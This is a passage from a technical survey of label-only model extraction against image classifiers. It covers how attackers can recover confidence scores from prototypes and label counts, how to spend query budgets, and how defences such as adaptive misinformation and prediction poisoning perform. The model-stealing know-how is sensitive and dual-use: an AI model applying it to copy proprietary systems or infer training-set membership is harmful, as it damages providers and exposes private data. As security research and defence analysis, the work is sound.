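"Prototype" has another meaning in this field. In *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) copied networks that return feature vectors instead of labels. They queried the target with ten altered copies of each image and called the average of the returned vectors the image's prototype. This method doesn't work with a label-only interface, which returns no vectors to average.

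#### Distances between random samples

Ye and colleagues tested a similar idea in their model inversion attack, as an alternative to the equal split. They took one random image from the top class and one from each of the other nine, measured the distances between them, and gave closer classes a larger share of the probability remaining after the top score. This did not improve the reconstructions much.

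They suspected that two random images indicate little about how similar their classes are. Using prototypes would have been a fairer test, because averaging many images removes most of the differences between individual ones. Their reconstruction network was also fairly insensitive to small changes in the score vector, so its output might not have reflected an improvement in the scores.

Their other results suggest that the real scores of the losing classes improved reconstruction. On FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, the reconstruction error was 0.221 with the recovered top score and the rest divided equally among the other classes, 0.219 with the real top score and zeros elsewhere, and 0.179 with all the real scores. The other three datasets showed the same pattern. Using distances between random images didn't recover this improvement.

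#### Soft labels from class similarity

More encouraging evidence comes from ordinary training on true labels. In *Semantic-embedded Similarity Prototype for Scene Recognition*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2023) softened the labels of photographs of places according to how similar the classes are. To measure this similarity, they used a separate network to record which of 150 kinds of object appeared in each photograph, then averaged these records over each class. By this measure, an auditorium is much more like a concert hall than like a bedroom.

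They turned the distances between class averages into soft labels, which gave similar classes more of the probability. The correct class's share rose during training, and the labels became hard after 20 passes through the data. The table shows test accuracy for two of the eight networks they tried, with similarity based on Euclidean distance.

| Network and dataset | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Class similarity |
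|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 67 indoor scenes | 76.49% | 76.42% | 79.40% |
| ResNet-50, 397 scenes | 60.42% | 59.03% | 62.06% |
| Swin Transformer, 67 indoor scenes | 88.68% | 88.66% | 88.91% |
| Swin Transformer, 397 scenes | 75.06% | 74.83% | 77.19% |

Across the eight networks and two datasets, class similarity beat label smoothing in all 16 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. Label smoothing was worse than hard labels in nine of them. This is fairly good evidence that it matters how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. But some of the gain may come from the gradual return to hard labels, which ordinary label smoothing doesn't include.

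Unlike extraction, the experiment used correct labels, photographs that all showed one of the classes, and similarities from an extra network that could recognise objects. It also gave every photograph of an auditorium the same soft label at any given point in training. An attacker could make class-level labels like these from the distances between prototypes. These labels would probably be less noisy than scores for individual images, but they would miss cases where a particular hummingbird image looks like a yellowthroat.

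### Images that belong to no class

Most of the ImageNet photographs that *Black-Box Dissector* used to copy the bird classifier showed no bird, but the target could only label them as bird species. The group labelled "Anna hummingbird" might contain flowers and fishing lures along with a few hummingbirds. The group's average is a useful prototype only if the attacker's features capture the similarities that led the target to give those images the same label.

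The softmax also doesn't measure how far an image is from the prototypes overall. Squared distances of 101, 102 and 104 give the same scores as 1, 2 and 4, although the first image is far from every class. Moving away from the data can even raise the top score. With two prototypes at 0 and 2 on a line and $T=1$, an image at 0 gets a score of 0.98 for the nearer class, while an image at −3, which is farther from both prototypes, gets more than 0.999999.

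A high score for such an image may be correct, since the target's final layer is usually linear too and the target may give it an equally high score, but the attacker can't tell from the label whether it does.

*Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2018) addresses the related problem of improving prototypes with unlabelled images when some of those images belong to none of the classes. One of its methods adds an extra cluster, centred at the origin of the feature space, to absorb the unrelated images. Another reduces the weight of images that lie unusually far from a prototype.

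An attacker could use the same distance-based weights when averaging each group, so that the fishing lures count for less. They could also add the extra cluster to the softmax and divide its share equally among the real classes. This would amount to label smoothing that is stronger for unfamiliar images. It would bring the recovered scores closer to the target's actual scores only if the target is less confident about such images.

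### Classes with several clusters or unequal spread

An average can be a poor summary even when every image shows the right class. Male common yellowthroats have a black mask and females don't, so their images may form two clusters. Suppose a single feature is 0 for males and 6 for females, with equal numbers of each, and the hummingbird prototype is at 2. The yellowthroat prototype is then at 3, where there are no yellowthroats. A male at 0 has a squared distance of 9 to its own prototype and 4 to the hummingbird's, so at $T=1$ the hummingbird class gets a score of 0.99.

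Giving each sex its own prototype solves the problem in this example. The nearest yellowthroat prototype is now at distance 0, and the yellowthroat's score is 0.98. But the attacker has to find the clusters without knowing how many there are, and each prototype averages fewer images. Snell and colleagues used one prototype per class because they could train the features to suit it, which an attacker with a fixed public model can't do.

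Classes can also differ in how widely their images are spread. For example, a narrow class might have a standard deviation of 1 in each of two features, and a wide class a standard deviation of 2. If an image has a squared distance of 9 to both prototypes, the formula gives each class 0.5. The Gaussian model with the correct spreads gives the narrow class 0.12 and the wide one 0.88, because the image is an outlier only for the narrow class.

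Ren and colleagues introduced a separate length scale for each cluster and divided the distances to that cluster by it. In their experiments, they fixed the scale at 1 for all the ordinary classes and learned it only for the extra cluster, so the results don't show whether separate scales help when classes differ in spread. An attacker would also have to estimate each class's spread from its images, which is difficult if there are only a few.

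### Rare labels

A target may return some labels thousands of times and others once or twice. An average of few images is imprecise, and the imprecision systematically lowers the scores of rare classes. Let $v$ be the average squared distance of a class's images from the class's true centre. For an image outside the group, the expected squared distance to a prototype made from $n$ images is

$$\text{true squared distance} + \frac{v}{n}.$$

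If $v$ is 4, the extra distance is 0.04 for a class with 100 images and 2 for a class with two images. At $T=1$, this cuts the rare class's score relative to the common class's to about one seventh of what it should be. Attackers can subtract an estimate of $v/n$, but this corrects only the average error, and the error for any particular class may still be large.

Snell and colleagues increased their method's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.2% by using five examples per class instead of one. They tested it on small ImageNet photographs from classes that the network had not seen in training, with five classes to choose from. An attacker's features may need more examples, since they were not trained for this task.

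A label that the target never returns has no prototype, so its score is zero for every image. The attacker can try to prevent this by choosing queries that produce a wider range of labels. Sanyal and colleagues trained their image generator with a loss term that rewards class variety and found that this raised the substitute's accuracy evenly across classes.

Unlabelled images can also improve the prototype of a rare class without further queries. The simplest version of Ren and colleagues' method scores each unlabelled image against the prototypes, then adds it to every class's average, weighted by its score for that class. Repeating this step did not improve the results. But a class with only two labelled images starts with a poor prototype, so images from other classes may score highly for it and move the prototype further from the true centre.

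Frequency also matters for the formula, which treats all classes as equally common. If the target returns "Anna hummingbird" ten times as often as "Common yellowthroat", an image equally close to both prototypes is more likely to get the hummingbird label. The attacker can correct for this by multiplying each class's exponential by that class's share of the transfer set before normalising. This makes sense for predicting the target's labels on similar images, but less so if the frequencies only reflect the choice of photographs, because a different pool would then give different scores for the same target.

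### Features that repeat the substitute's mistakes

Early in an attack, the substitute has been trained on few labels, so its features are unreliable. Suppose they depend on the background and place all birds photographed against green leaves close together. The prototypes of species that live among leaves will then be close to one another, even if the target distinguishes those species easily. The attacker computes soft labels from these distances, so training the substitute on them reinforces the false similarity, and the new features may contain the same error.

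The returned labels limit the error because they identify the top class, but they don't correct the order of the other classes, which the prototypes are supposed to supply. The averaged soft labels in *Black-Box Dissector* carry a similar risk because they also come from the substitute's predictions.

Using a public pretrained model for the features breaks the loop, because that model doesn't change as the substitute learns. But its features may measure similarity differently from the target's. If the target relies on green backgrounds, a public model that doesn't use them will miss some of the classes that the target scores almost as high as its top prediction. The resulting soft labels might make the substitute more accurate but reduce its fidelity to the target.

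An attacker who prefers the substitute's features can start with $\lambda$ close to 1, so that early training relies almost entirely on the returned labels. They can then lower $\lambda$ as the nearest prototype matches the target's label more often on held-out images. This check covers only the top class, so the ranking of the other classes can still be poor even when the match rate is high.

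## When recovered scores improve a substitute

A recovered score is useful only if it trains the substitute better than the hard label it replaces. If recovering it takes extra queries, it must also improve the substitute more than using those queries to label new images would. Whether these conditions hold depends on the attacker's images, the number of classes, and the substitute's quality and purpose.

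### Bias and variance

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, explain why soft labels can help. In ordinary training data, the label of an ambiguous image depends partly on chance. Suppose that among images resembling one blurred digit, 60% are 3s, 30% are 8s and 10% are 5s. The digit has only one label in each training set, and that label might differ between sets, so the average loss varies too. A soft label of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) removes this variation. An inaccurate soft label also removes it, but adds *bias*, an error that more data does not average out.

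Let $v$ be the variance in an image's loss that comes from drawing its label at random, and let $b$ be the error in the average loss that inaccurate soft labels cause. With $N$ images, the random labels add $v/N$ to the mean squared error of the average loss, and the soft labels add $b^2$. Leaving aside the variation that comes from the choice of images, soft labels are better when

$$b^2 < \frac{v}{N}.$$

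If the substitute gives the three digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $v$ is about 0.10. For the soft labels to do better, the bias must stay below 0.01 with 1,000 such images and below 0.002 with 30,000, so an attacker with more images needs more accurate scores to benefit from them.

This argument applies only partly to extraction, because a target normally returns the same label each time for the same image. Similar images on opposite sides of a decision boundary do get different labels, and these act much like noise if the substitute can't separate the images. But most of the error in a hard label is itself bias, because the label gives the top class a probability of 1 whatever probability the target gave it.

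### How wrong a recovered score can be

The gradient at $T=1$ is $q-y$, so training on a label $y$ instead of the target's real scores $p$ changes the gradient by $p-y$, whatever the substitute currently predicts. The squared length of $p-y$ is a simple measure of how misleading the label is.

Let $u$ be the total probability that the target gives to all the losing classes, and let $r_k$ be the share of $u$ that goes to class $k$. A recovered score gives the losing classes a total of $s$, with shares $\hat r_k$. Expanding the squares shows that it is less misleading than the hard label exactly when

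$$s < 2u\,\frac{1+\sum_k \hat r_k r_k}{1+\sum_k \hat r_k^2}.$$

If the shares are correct, $s$ can be up to $2u$. If the recovered score assigns all of $s$ to a class that the target scores at zero, the limit falls to $u$. The table applies these limits to a recovered score of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| Target's real scores | Squared error of the hard label | Squared error of the recovered score |
|---|---|---|
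| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.096 |

In the second row, the recovered score ranks the two rivals in the wrong order but still beats the hard label. In the third, it ranks them correctly but does much worse, because the target was confident in its top class and the recovered score gives that class a lower probability. This may be why random scores lowered accuracy in Wang's experiments, since a target is usually confident about its own training images.

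An attacker can't check the condition for a particular image, because labels don't reveal $u$. Training on scores closer to the real ones also doesn't guarantee higher fidelity, because the hard label already gives the correct top class. Soft labels can raise fidelity only by helping the substitute generalise from a limited number of images.

### What 30,000 queries can buy

An attacker with 30,000 queries can either label 30,000 images once each or query 1,500 images and 19 occluded copies of each. Nineteen copies give only a rough estimate of class frequencies. The standard error is 0.09 for a class with a frequency of 0.2, and a class with a frequency of 0.05 never appears for 38% of images. The attacker can also train on the occluded copies, but 20 versions of one photograph usually improve a substitute less than 20 different photographs do.

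*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) provides data for estimating this tradeoff. It tests 180 attack configurations against three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using only hard labels. The table shows the fidelity of ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 substitutes at two budgets that differ by a factor of 20, the same ratio as between 1,500 and 30,000.

| Images sent to the target | Target | 1,000 images | 20,000 images | Gain in points |
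|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | Trained from scratch | 82.50% | 92.40% | 9.90 |
| CINIC-10, photographs of the same ten classes | Trained from scratch | 71.49% | 87.52% | 16.03 |
| Images from a diffusion model | Trained from scratch | 66.32% | 76.19% | 9.87 |
| Images from a diffusion model | Pretrained on ImageNet | 67.10% | 69.16% | 2.06 |

In the first three rows, scores for the smaller set would have to raise accuracy by 10 to 16 points to match the larger set. In the *Black-Box Dissector* comparison, attacks on CIFAR-10 lost an average of only 5.71 points of accuracy without real scores. Scores probably help more with 1,500 images than with 30,000, but counts from 19 copies are much less accurate than real scores. The last row is more favourable because adding images of that kind had almost stopped improving accuracy.

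Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, report a much larger benefit from real scores. They pretrained a substitute on 200,000 generated images, using the class names in the prompts as labels, and then queried a CIFAR-10 target. With 5,000 queries, the substitute reached 81.51% accuracy from hard labels and 88.8% from scores. With 200,000 hard labels, it reached only 87.86%. On these figures, an attacker could use dozens of queries per image to recover a good score and still do better than by using those queries to label more images.

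The paper is inconsistent, though. One passage reports 87% for 5,000 queries in what seems to be the hard-label setting, which would reduce the advantage of using scores to less than two points. The lower figure is more plausible because another passage reports 84.22% for 10,000 queries.

These calculations apply to methods that query many versions of each image. Guided erasing needs about one extra query per image and prototype distances need none, so prototype scores are worth using if they train a better substitute than hard labels do.

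### Images that resemble the target's data

The gain from real scores is a rough upper limit on the gain from recovered scores, and with suitable images it can be very small. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave attackers between 1% and 100% of a target's own training data. They trained substitutes on the target's full scores, on its hard labels, and on the true labels, which require no queries to the target. All three substitutes reached nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a task about the relation between two sentences. With 30% of the images, they also learned at about the same speed.

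Shafran and colleagues conclude that such a target is only a source of labels, and that other sources are sometimes cheaper. By their estimate, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images through Amazon's service would cost $2,400. An attacker who needs only 3,000 labels saves money as long as the target charges less than $0.80 per query. If the attacker sends 19 occluded copies with each image, that limit falls to $0.04, Amazon's price per label.

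Scores helped more when the attacker had few real images and used other inputs for the rest of the query budget, which was fixed at the size of the original training set.

| Share of training images held | Other queries | Hard labels | Full scores | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random images | 26.43% | 47.24% | 20.81 |
| 1% | House numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% | 7.19 |
| 10% | Random images | 81.31% | 82.56% | 1.25 |

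Recovered scores could therefore help most when the attacker has poor images, but prototypes and saliency maps are least reliable for those images.

Scores don't always help when the attacker's queries poorly match the target's data. In a case study in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), the target classified medical images with 85.72% accuracy, and the attacker queried it with small everyday photographs and a different kind of medical image. The substitute did worse with soft labels than with hard labels, reaching 37.06% against 40.15% according to the text, or 34.69% against 36.32% according to the results table. The table's hard-label figure is probably the right one, because the next stage of the case study starts from a model with 36.32% accuracy.

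Hard labels do better in both versions, by 3.1 points in one and 1.6 in the other. Wang and Luan don't mention repeated runs, so the difference could be chance. The result is still unusual. Oliynyk and colleagues compared image attacks and report that every earlier paper that tested both outputs found that probabilities gave better substitutes. Hard labels may have done better here because a target's scores on unfamiliar images are a poor guide to how it treats the test images.

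The survey also compares full scores with labels on a CIFAR-10 target. When the target returned only labels, accuracy fell from 87.32% to 83.51% with natural photographs as queries, and from 75.50% to 62.55% with queries made by altering a small starting set. This fits the pattern that scores matter more when the queries are worse.

That comparison may also test label counting directly. It includes a "smoothing" attack, which appears to average the target's answers over several altered copies of each image. Against the label-only target, it reached 86.16%, recovering 2.65 of the 3.81 points lost with natural photographs. If the attack does work this way, averaged labels help, but it used several queries per image, and it isn't clear whether using those queries on new photographs would have helped more.

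### Many classes and close rivals

A label leaves out more scores when there are more classes. Shi and colleagues tested both labels and scores on seven datasets, five with ten classes and two with many more.

| Dataset | Classes | Queries | Hard labels | Real scores | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 81.51% | 88.8% | 7.3 |
| ImageNette | 10 | 1,000 | 69.97% | 83.9% | 13.9 |
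| ImageFruit | 10 | 130 | 62.36% | 70.8% | 8.4 |
| ImageYellow | 10 | 50 | 64.14% | 82.4% | 18.3 |
| ImageSquawk | 10 | 30 | 73.64% | 83.6% | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 150,000 | 60.51% | 72.3% | 11.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 200,000 | 45.97% | 58.5% | 12.5 |

The two tasks with many classes gained more than CIFAR-10, even though their budgets were at least 30 times as large. But two of the ten-class tasks gained even more, so the number of classes is not the only factor. The paper's introduction gives 79.19% for ImageNette with hard labels, which would cut ImageNette's gain to under five points. The same number appears in the paper's results for a different CIFAR-10 target, so it is probably a copying error.

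The 18-point gain from 50 queries is large, and recovering scores for 50 images at 100 queries each would take only 5,000 queries. If these results replicate, recovered scores may therefore be most promising for a pretrained substitute with a very small transfer set.

More classes also make the scores harder to recover from either occlusion counts or prototypes. How much the order of the rivals matters depends on the image. Suppose that a target has 200 classes and all of the score outside the top class falls on a single rival. A recovered label with the right top score and the remainder split equally among the other 199 classes removes about half of the hard label's squared error, and identifying the rival would remove the rest.

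For the hummingbird image from the earlier sections, the same equal split removes about 98% of the squared error, because the remaining probability is spread over many species. But it gives the yellowthroat only 0.004 instead of 0.1165, so, as with label smoothing, training can still lower that species' probability when it should raise it. This mistake adds little to the squared error, but it affects the species most likely to be confused with the hummingbird. Correct rankings can therefore be useful even when an equal split removes most of the squared error.

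### A good enough substitute and a sensible temperature

Saliency maps and prototypes are unreliable while the substitute is weak, but no study described so far measures how good the substitute must be before its maps or features help. Research on *active learning*, in which the current substitute chooses the next images to query, offers a rough guide.

Oliynyk and colleagues found that active learning with generated images raised fidelity by 3.3 to 5.2 points at a budget of 10,000 queries. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.1. They suggest that a substitute trained on so few images can't yet identify valuable images. The same weakness would affect guided erasing and prototypes based on the substitute's features.

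Pretraining can reduce the problem. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same target, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.50% fidelity, while a smaller network trained from scratch reached 51.01%. This 31-point difference is larger than any gain from scores in the experiments above. The best architecture also depended on the amount of data. ResNet-18 often beat the larger ResNet-34 at small budgets, even when the target was a ResNet-34.

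The temperature determines how much probability a recovered score gives to the losing classes, and therefore whether $s$ stays below its limit. A single temperature can work well for uncertain images and badly for confident ones. Choosing the temperature by agreement with the target on held-out images works only if those images are a fair test.

Held-out generated images may be too easy to help choose a temperature. With a pretrained target, substitutes agreed with it on 97.10% of these images at both 10,000 and 20,000 queries, but their fidelity on real CIFAR-10 images was only 70.63% and 69.16%, respectively. Scores that close to 100% leave little room to distinguish good temperatures from bad ones. CINIC-10 was a better guide because agreement on its held-out images generally rose with fidelity on CIFAR-10, although it understated that fidelity.

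### The accuracy of the target

Oliynyk and colleagues found that more accurate targets were easier to copy. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and matching architectures, fidelity was 90.61% for a target with 91.76% accuracy and 96.84% for one with 97.14%. They describe the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, but it is a tendency rather than a mathematical limit, since one of their substitutes reached 91.95% fidelity to the target with 91.76% accuracy.

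Substitutes copy correct answers much more reliably than mistakes. For a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the substitute matched 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its wrong ones. Real scores might help with mistakes, because a target that mislabels an image may still give the true class a high score. But if the true class and the predicted class have almost equal scores, a small error in a recovered score can reverse their order.

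In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from theory how easy a target is to copy. They used the *neural tangent kernel*, which approximates a very wide network by a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients, and the matrix $\Theta$ contains these values for all pairs of training images.

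Let $\Delta$ be the change in the target's outputs on those images during its training. The theory measures the complexity of the target by

$$C = \Delta^\top \Theta^{-1}\Delta,$$

which roughly reflects how far the target's weights had to move. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of inputs on which substitute and target disagree is at most

$$L_\gamma + \frac{4K\,C\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}\Theta}}{\gamma N} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M_0/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

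$L_\gamma$ is the share of the $N$ queried images on which the substitute's logit for the target's label does not exceed the largest other logit by more than a chosen margin $\gamma$. $K$ is the number of classes, $\operatorname{Tr}\Theta$ is the sum of $\Theta$'s diagonal entries, and $M_0$ depends on $\gamma$, $N$, $K$ and the largest kernel value. The guarantee is weaker for a more complex target.

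The last term gives some support for using more images. Reducing $N$ from 30,000 to 1,500 makes this term about 4.5 times as large, apart from a small change in the logarithm. The middle term doesn't change with $N$ in such a simple way, because $C$ and $\Theta$ also depend on the images. However, the bound assumes that the attacker sees all the target's probabilities and knows its architecture and starting weights, so it can't show how much scores help compared with labels alone.

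Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on 16 architectures and five datasets by predicting which of two targets an attacker could copy more closely. When the attacker saw only labels, predictions from the theoretical measure $C$ alone were right for 51.67% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Predictions from the targets' accuracy alone were far better, at 91.67%, and combining it with $C$ raised this only to 92.08%.

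An accurate, confident target assigns little probability to classes other than its top prediction, so $u$ is small for most images. Recovered scores may therefore help least with the targets that are easiest to copy from labels.

### The purpose of the copy

Scores that reflect real similarities between classes, but not the target's own confusions, can raise accuracy without raising fidelity.

A substitute's accuracy can rise while its adversarial examples become less successful against the target. When Shi and colleagues pretrained a substitute on generated images, its accuracy kept rising, but the success rate of its adversarial examples rose quickly over the first five passes through the data and then fell. Later, as the number of hard-label queries grew from 10,000 to 200,000, accuracy rose by less than four points while the success rate rose from 68.79% to 99.32%.

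The size of that second change is doubtful, because the paper's main results give only 70.79% for the same kind of attack at 150,000 queries. But both figures come from hard labels alone, so recovered scores aren't necessary for transfer. How the attacker makes the examples can matter more. Oliynyk and colleagues used a method that makes very small changes, and at most 16% of their examples transferred.

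Recovered scores seem naturally suited to membership inference, since a model's confidence often differs between records that were in its training data and records that were not. In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) used tables of location, shopping and hospital records to test whether a substitute trained on hard labels is enough for this purpose. Their attack starts with a small set of records, alters them at random, and queries those on which the substitute is least certain, favoring varied records that resemble its earlier mistakes.

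They then measured how far each record lay from the substitute's decision boundary, without querying the target again. The table compares this attack with the same attack on the target. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Records | Queries | Fidelity | AUC on the substitute | AUC on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
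| Location | 100,000 | 91.3% | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Shopping | 100,000 | 72.7% | 0.715 | 0.873 |
| Shopping | 1 million | 96.2% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Hospital | 1 million | 88.6% | 0.811 | 0.842 |

The paper's text gives the shopping figure as 0.865 at 100,000 queries, but its table lists 0.715 for that number of queries, which is consistent with the lower fidelity. With enough queries, the substitutes revealed almost as much about membership as the targets did, without recovered scores. A direct label-only attack takes about 10,000 queries per record, so a million queries would test only 100 records.

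Oksuz and colleagues deliberately used targets that had memorised their training data, which makes members easier to detect. On the hospital records, their substitute also remained worse than the target at low false positive rates, where an accusation of membership is most credible. A substitute that copied the target's confidence more closely might close that gap, but they didn't test one.

### Spending queries on better images

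An attacker can also look for more useful images instead of learning more about each one. In an early label-only example, Sanyal and colleagues trained a generator to do this in 2022. With about 8 million queries, their substitute reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95.5% for the target. A version that used the target's probabilities reached 91.24%, so even that many labels did not fully replace the scores.

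In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in Hard Label Setting*, Pei and colleagues (2025) designed their generator to make images near the decision boundaries between many classes. They also trained on altered copies of the images without querying the target on those copies.

Public image generators have since made a much larger difference. Using a diffusion model and active learning, Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 hard labels. An earlier label-only attack with artificial images had reached 78.72% with 20 million queries, 2,000 times as many. Oliynyk and colleagues also started their substitute from ImageNet weights, so the generated images don't account for all of the improvement. Two earlier attacks were more accurate, at 84.51% and 87.93%, but each used 8 million queries.

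In the attack by Shi and colleagues, pretraining on generated images alone gave the CIFAR-10 substitute 80.6% accuracy before the attacker sent any queries. After 5,000 queries, the substitute reached 81.8% with pretraining and 47.9% without it. This 33.9-point gain from pretraining is more than four times the gain from real scores on the same task.

They also compared the two strategies using 5,000 hard-label queries each. Wang's zero-shot method, which recovers scores from boundary distances, reached 10.83% accuracy, and the generator of Sanyal and colleagues reached 11.17%, both close to guessing. Wang used 5,000 queries per image, so this budget recovers scores for only one image. It is also far too small to train a generator. The comparison therefore shows that both methods fail with few queries, but it does not show which strategy is better.

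None of these studies compares one label per image with recovered scores for fewer images while keeping the images, the substitute and the total number of queries fixed. *Black-Box Dissector* comes closest because it beats attacks that use the same number of queries entirely on new images, but it doesn't recover scores from its erased copies.

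## How defenders can make recovered scores less useful

### Returning only labels

Withholding confidence scores is the easiest defence, since the provider only has to leave them out of the answer. It is much more effective on some tasks than on others. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) trained substitute models on 50,000 queries, starting from pretrained networks. Without the scores, the substitutes' accuracy was 0.2 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 23.4 points lower on a dataset of 200 bird species.

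Returning only labels also deprives honest users of the scores. A birdwatching app that receives only a species name can't ask for a better photograph when the score is low. Wu, Fu and colleagues object in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* that label-only answers rule out some applications and make a service less transparent. The provider could add a "low confidence" warning, but a warning with a fixed cut-off would reveal something about the scale of the scores that labels alone don't.

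Labels alone also leak information about the training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* concludes that labels were enough for membership inference wherever it had worked with scores.

### Changing the probabilities but not the label

Some defences distort the probabilities but keep the same top class, so the service stays as accurate. If the interface returns only the top class, such a defence has no effect. The attacker gets the same label for every input with or without it, so the label counts, boundary distances and prototypes are also the same.

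Orekondy and colleagues tested two defences of this kind. Both lowered the accuracy of substitutes trained on the returned probabilities by at least 20% on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, an attacker recovered most or all of the lost accuracy by training on the top labels alone. *ADS-C* (2026), a newer defence, also assumes an attacker who trains on the returned probabilities.

### Changing some of the labels

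A defence has to return some wrong labels to affect a label-only attacker. The simplest way is to flip labels at random. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) flipped 10% of a target's answers and found that extraction still worked.

Randomly flipping labels is a poor defence against recovered scores in particular, because it makes the target less accurate for honest users but barely degrades the attacker's averages. With ten classes, flipping 10% of labels lowers a target's accuracy from 91.56% to about 82.5%. A label frequency of $p$ becomes $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)/9$, which leaves the classes in the same order. Each prototype moves about a tenth of the way towards the average of the other classes, which has roughly the same effect as a higher temperature.

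#### Adaptive misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, return wrong answers only for inputs that look unlike the training data. They train a second model $\hat f$ to give the correct class a low probability, by minimising $-\log(1-\hat f_c(x))$ for the true class $c$. The service then mixes the two models' probabilities:

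$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the target's probability vector, $y_{\max}$ is its highest entry, and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\nu = 1000$, $\alpha$ drops from almost 1 to about 0.00005 as the top score rises from 0.01 below the threshold to 0.01 above it. At $\tau = 0.5$, the hummingbird image, whose top score is 0.1364, would get its label from the misinformation model.

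Adaptive misinformation should interfere with label counting. Adding noise or a patch to an input often lowers the top score. Once that score falls below the threshold $\tau$, the attacker counts a label chosen by the misinformation model, which needn't be a class that the real model scored close to the top one. Kariyappa and Qureshi didn't test the defense against label counting.

With the switch, scaling the logits also changes which inputs fall below $\tau$. In principle, an attacker could therefore use the labels to learn something about the scale, which an undefended label-only interface hides.

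The defence assumes that attackers send unfamiliar images and honest users don't. It therefore returns correct labels to an attacker whose images resemble the training data, and mislabels an honest user's unusual photograph. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that uses an ensemble of distilled models and is designed to avoid this assumption.

#### Prediction poisoning

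Orekondy and colleagues instead try to send the substitute's training in the wrong direction. Let $y$ be the target's probabilities and $\tilde y$ the altered ones. The defender can't see the substitute, so they use a stand-in network and compute $G$, the matrix of gradients of its log-probabilities with respect to its weights. Training on $y$ moves the weights in the direction $G^\top y$. The defence looks for the $\tilde y$ whose direction differs most:

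$$\max_{\tilde y}\left\lVert \frac{G^\top\tilde y}{\lVert G^\top\tilde y\rVert_2}-\frac{G^\top y}{\lVert G^\top y\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert y-\tilde y\rVert_1\le\epsilon$$

In practice, the defense tries each one-hot vector, picks the one that gives the largest difference, and moves $y$ towards it until the total change reaches $\epsilon$.

The label is more likely to change when the target's confidence is low. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5. If the top class has 0.90 and the class that the defence picks has 0.02, the new values are about 0.67 and 0.27, and the label stays the same. If they start at 0.40 and 0.30, they become about 0.26 and 0.55, and the label changes. A label-only attacker therefore gets wrong labels mainly for low-confidence images, where recovered scores could also help most.

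On the bird classifier, the defence cut the accuracy of a substitute trained on probabilities from 65.1% to 41.9%, while lowering the target's accuracy by 2 points. Training on labels alone was the attacker's best response. In the CIFAR-10 test of such responses, the defence still lowered the substitute's accuracy by 9 points.

#### Comparing defences at equal cost

Wu and colleagues compared defences at settings that lowered the target's accuracy by the same amount. Their own defence multiplies the probability vector by a fixed matrix, which they optimise to mislead a substitute. The table shows the accuracy of substitutes copying a CIFAR-10 target when each defence lowered the target's accuracy by one percentage point.

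| Attacker's images | No defence | Prediction poisoning | Adaptive misinformation | Noise matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.17% | 80.57% | 77.10% | 61.79% |
| ImageNet photographs of similar classes | 91.78% | 88.67% | 87.55% | 84.10% |

All three defences were less effective when the attacker's images resembled the target's data. These attackers trained on probabilities. The optimised matrix keeps the largest entry of each row on the diagonal, so if the target is certain of a class, that class remains the top prediction and a label-only attacker gets the same label.

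### Tests against *Black-Box Dissector*

*Black-Box Dissector* tests adaptive misinformation and prediction poisoning against label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. The last row shows the most accurate of three earlier attacks at each setting.

| Accuracy | No defence | Misinformation, $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.7$ | $\tau=0.9$ | Poisoning, $\epsilon=0.5$ | $\epsilon=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 91.56% | 91.23% | 89.10% | 85.14% | 91.56% | 89.45% |
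| *Black-Box Dissector* | 80.47% | 79.95% | 78.25% | 74.40% | 80.01% | 79.23% |
| Without averaged soft labels | 79.02% | 78.66% | 73.61% | 61.81% | 78.87% | 76.49% |
| Best earlier attack | 74.44% | 74.13% | 73.61% | 54.98% | 73.75% | 65.83% |

At the strongest misinformation setting, the target lost 6.42 points and the substitute lost 6.07, so the defence hurt honest users slightly more than the attacker. With prediction poisoning at $\epsilon=0.8$, the target lost 2.11 points and the substitute lost 1.24. The same settings worked much better against the earlier attacks, the best of which lost 19.46 points under misinformation and 8.61 under poisoning.

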